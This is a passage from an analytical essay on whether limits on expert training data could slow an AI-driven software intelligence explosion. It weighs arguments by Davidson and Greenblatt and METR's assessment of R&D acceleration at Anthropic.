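Without the handicap, each improvement in this example would take half as long as the last, so the handicap has to double each time to cancel the acceleration. If the explosion is slower, the handicap doesn't need to grow as fast to stop it. With an r of 1.4, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by about a third at each step would be enough.

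Davidson expects a constant handicap because AI systems above the human-quality ceiling can't rely on human examples for either the next improvement or the one after it, so both should be harder by a similar amount. This makes sense for the loss of human examples, but other difficulties could keep growing. For example, if each generation of AI produces work that is harder to check than the last, making reliable training data will take up a growing share of the research effort.

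The ceiling could also mean that r will be higher than past trends suggest. Forethought considers the possibility that data has been getting harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. If so, past progress already includes a small extra slowdown each year, which would end once AI systems had passed the ceiling. Davidson thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, because creating data from scratch is so different from collecting it from people.

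A developer could use its own records to find out whether the handicap is constant or growing. For each new model, it could compare the cost of making the data with the cost of all the other research needed for the same gain in capability. The handicap is constant if this ratio stays the same from one model to the next, and growing if the ratio keeps rising. Some people guess that developers use around 20% of their compute to generate data, according to Transformer. If that share rose to 40% and then 60% over the next few generations without faster gains in capability, an explosion would look less likely.

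A developer could look for a fixed delay by tracking the time between noticing a weakness in a model and having the data that fixes it. If that still took a week when the rest of the research had become ten times faster, data collection would eventually limit how fast progress could go.

Researchers could test how much the ceiling matters by looking at subjects in which models already outperform the experts who make their data. Davidson points out that data has been getting close to the ceiling in many areas. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, which Davidson finds plausible, the ceiling's effect is probably small. Nobody seems to have published measurements of any of these things.

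### What a cap on expert data would do

Greenblatt estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on expert data were capped at about $100 million a year. By one estimate, each major developer spends about ten times that on human-made data. Greenblatt's figure suggests how much progress might be lost if purchases of expert data stopped growing.

Besides the small size of data budgets, Greenblatt argues that research on how to make better data would continue under the cap, and he thinks AI systems are especially good at speeding it up. He also argues that most labelling requires decent judgement rather than expertise the model lacks, so AI systems could do much of it. Finally, he says skills seem to transfer between subjects reasonably well, which would explain Anthropic's gains in mathematics and cybersecurity without many specialist labellers.

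Greenblatt told Patel that removing the last two doublings of expert data, or three quarters of it, wouldn't make a huge difference either. Patel cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize as a sign of how much developers value such data. He also thinks the models of 2022 needed human experts to become good at coding. But today's models can build many of their own training tasks, which those models couldn't do, so expert data may have been essential then and may be much less important now.

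The 25% figure refers to AI progress as a whole, which includes gains from using more compute. Greenblatt estimates, very roughly, that matching five years of AI progress without extra compute would take eight years of algorithmic progress. By that conversion, software accounts for about five eighths of AI progress. If the cap slowed AI progress by the full 25% and all of the loss came from software, software progress would be 40% slower. A 40% reduction in r would lower it from 1.4 to about 0.8, so data could stop the acceleration even if the slowdown stayed within Greenblatt's upper limit.

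Greenblatt also proposed a way to test how much human experts matter. A strong model would build two post-training pipelines, one using today's best methods with hardly any experts and the other using 2024 methods with a huge number of experts. Greenblatt expects the pipeline with few experts to do quite well. The test would need careful design, because a model may not be able to train another model to be better than itself.

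### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether data is already holding back AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

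METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as finding no evidence that a lack of data, compute or new algorithms would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't fully check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

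No input was fixed during the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for that expansion brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

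Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. The equation has no term for data, so it can't show how much of the speed-up came from more or better data.

Anthropic staff report much larger gains. Those who use its most capable internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In Tadepalli's equation, 12 times the labour with the same research compute would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate of two. The staff may be overestimating their productivity, and not everyone at Anthropic uses that model. Data or something else could also be limiting progress, but the figures don't show which.

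METR's finding is evidence against a severe data shortage now. If expert data were already the main limit, doubling the rate of progress would probably have required the supply of that data to grow much faster. But Mercor, the largest supplier with public figures, grew more slowly in the second half of 2026 than in the first. Anthropic's purchases aren't public, however, and it could have made more data in-house.

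The finding is much less informative about an explosion in which the supply of expert data stopped growing. At the time, Anthropic's spending on research compute was rising about fivefold a year, and data suppliers were still expanding. METR also measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, for which AI systems can most easily generate and check their own training data. A shortage of data on research taste or other hard-to-check skills could therefore have little effect on METR's results.
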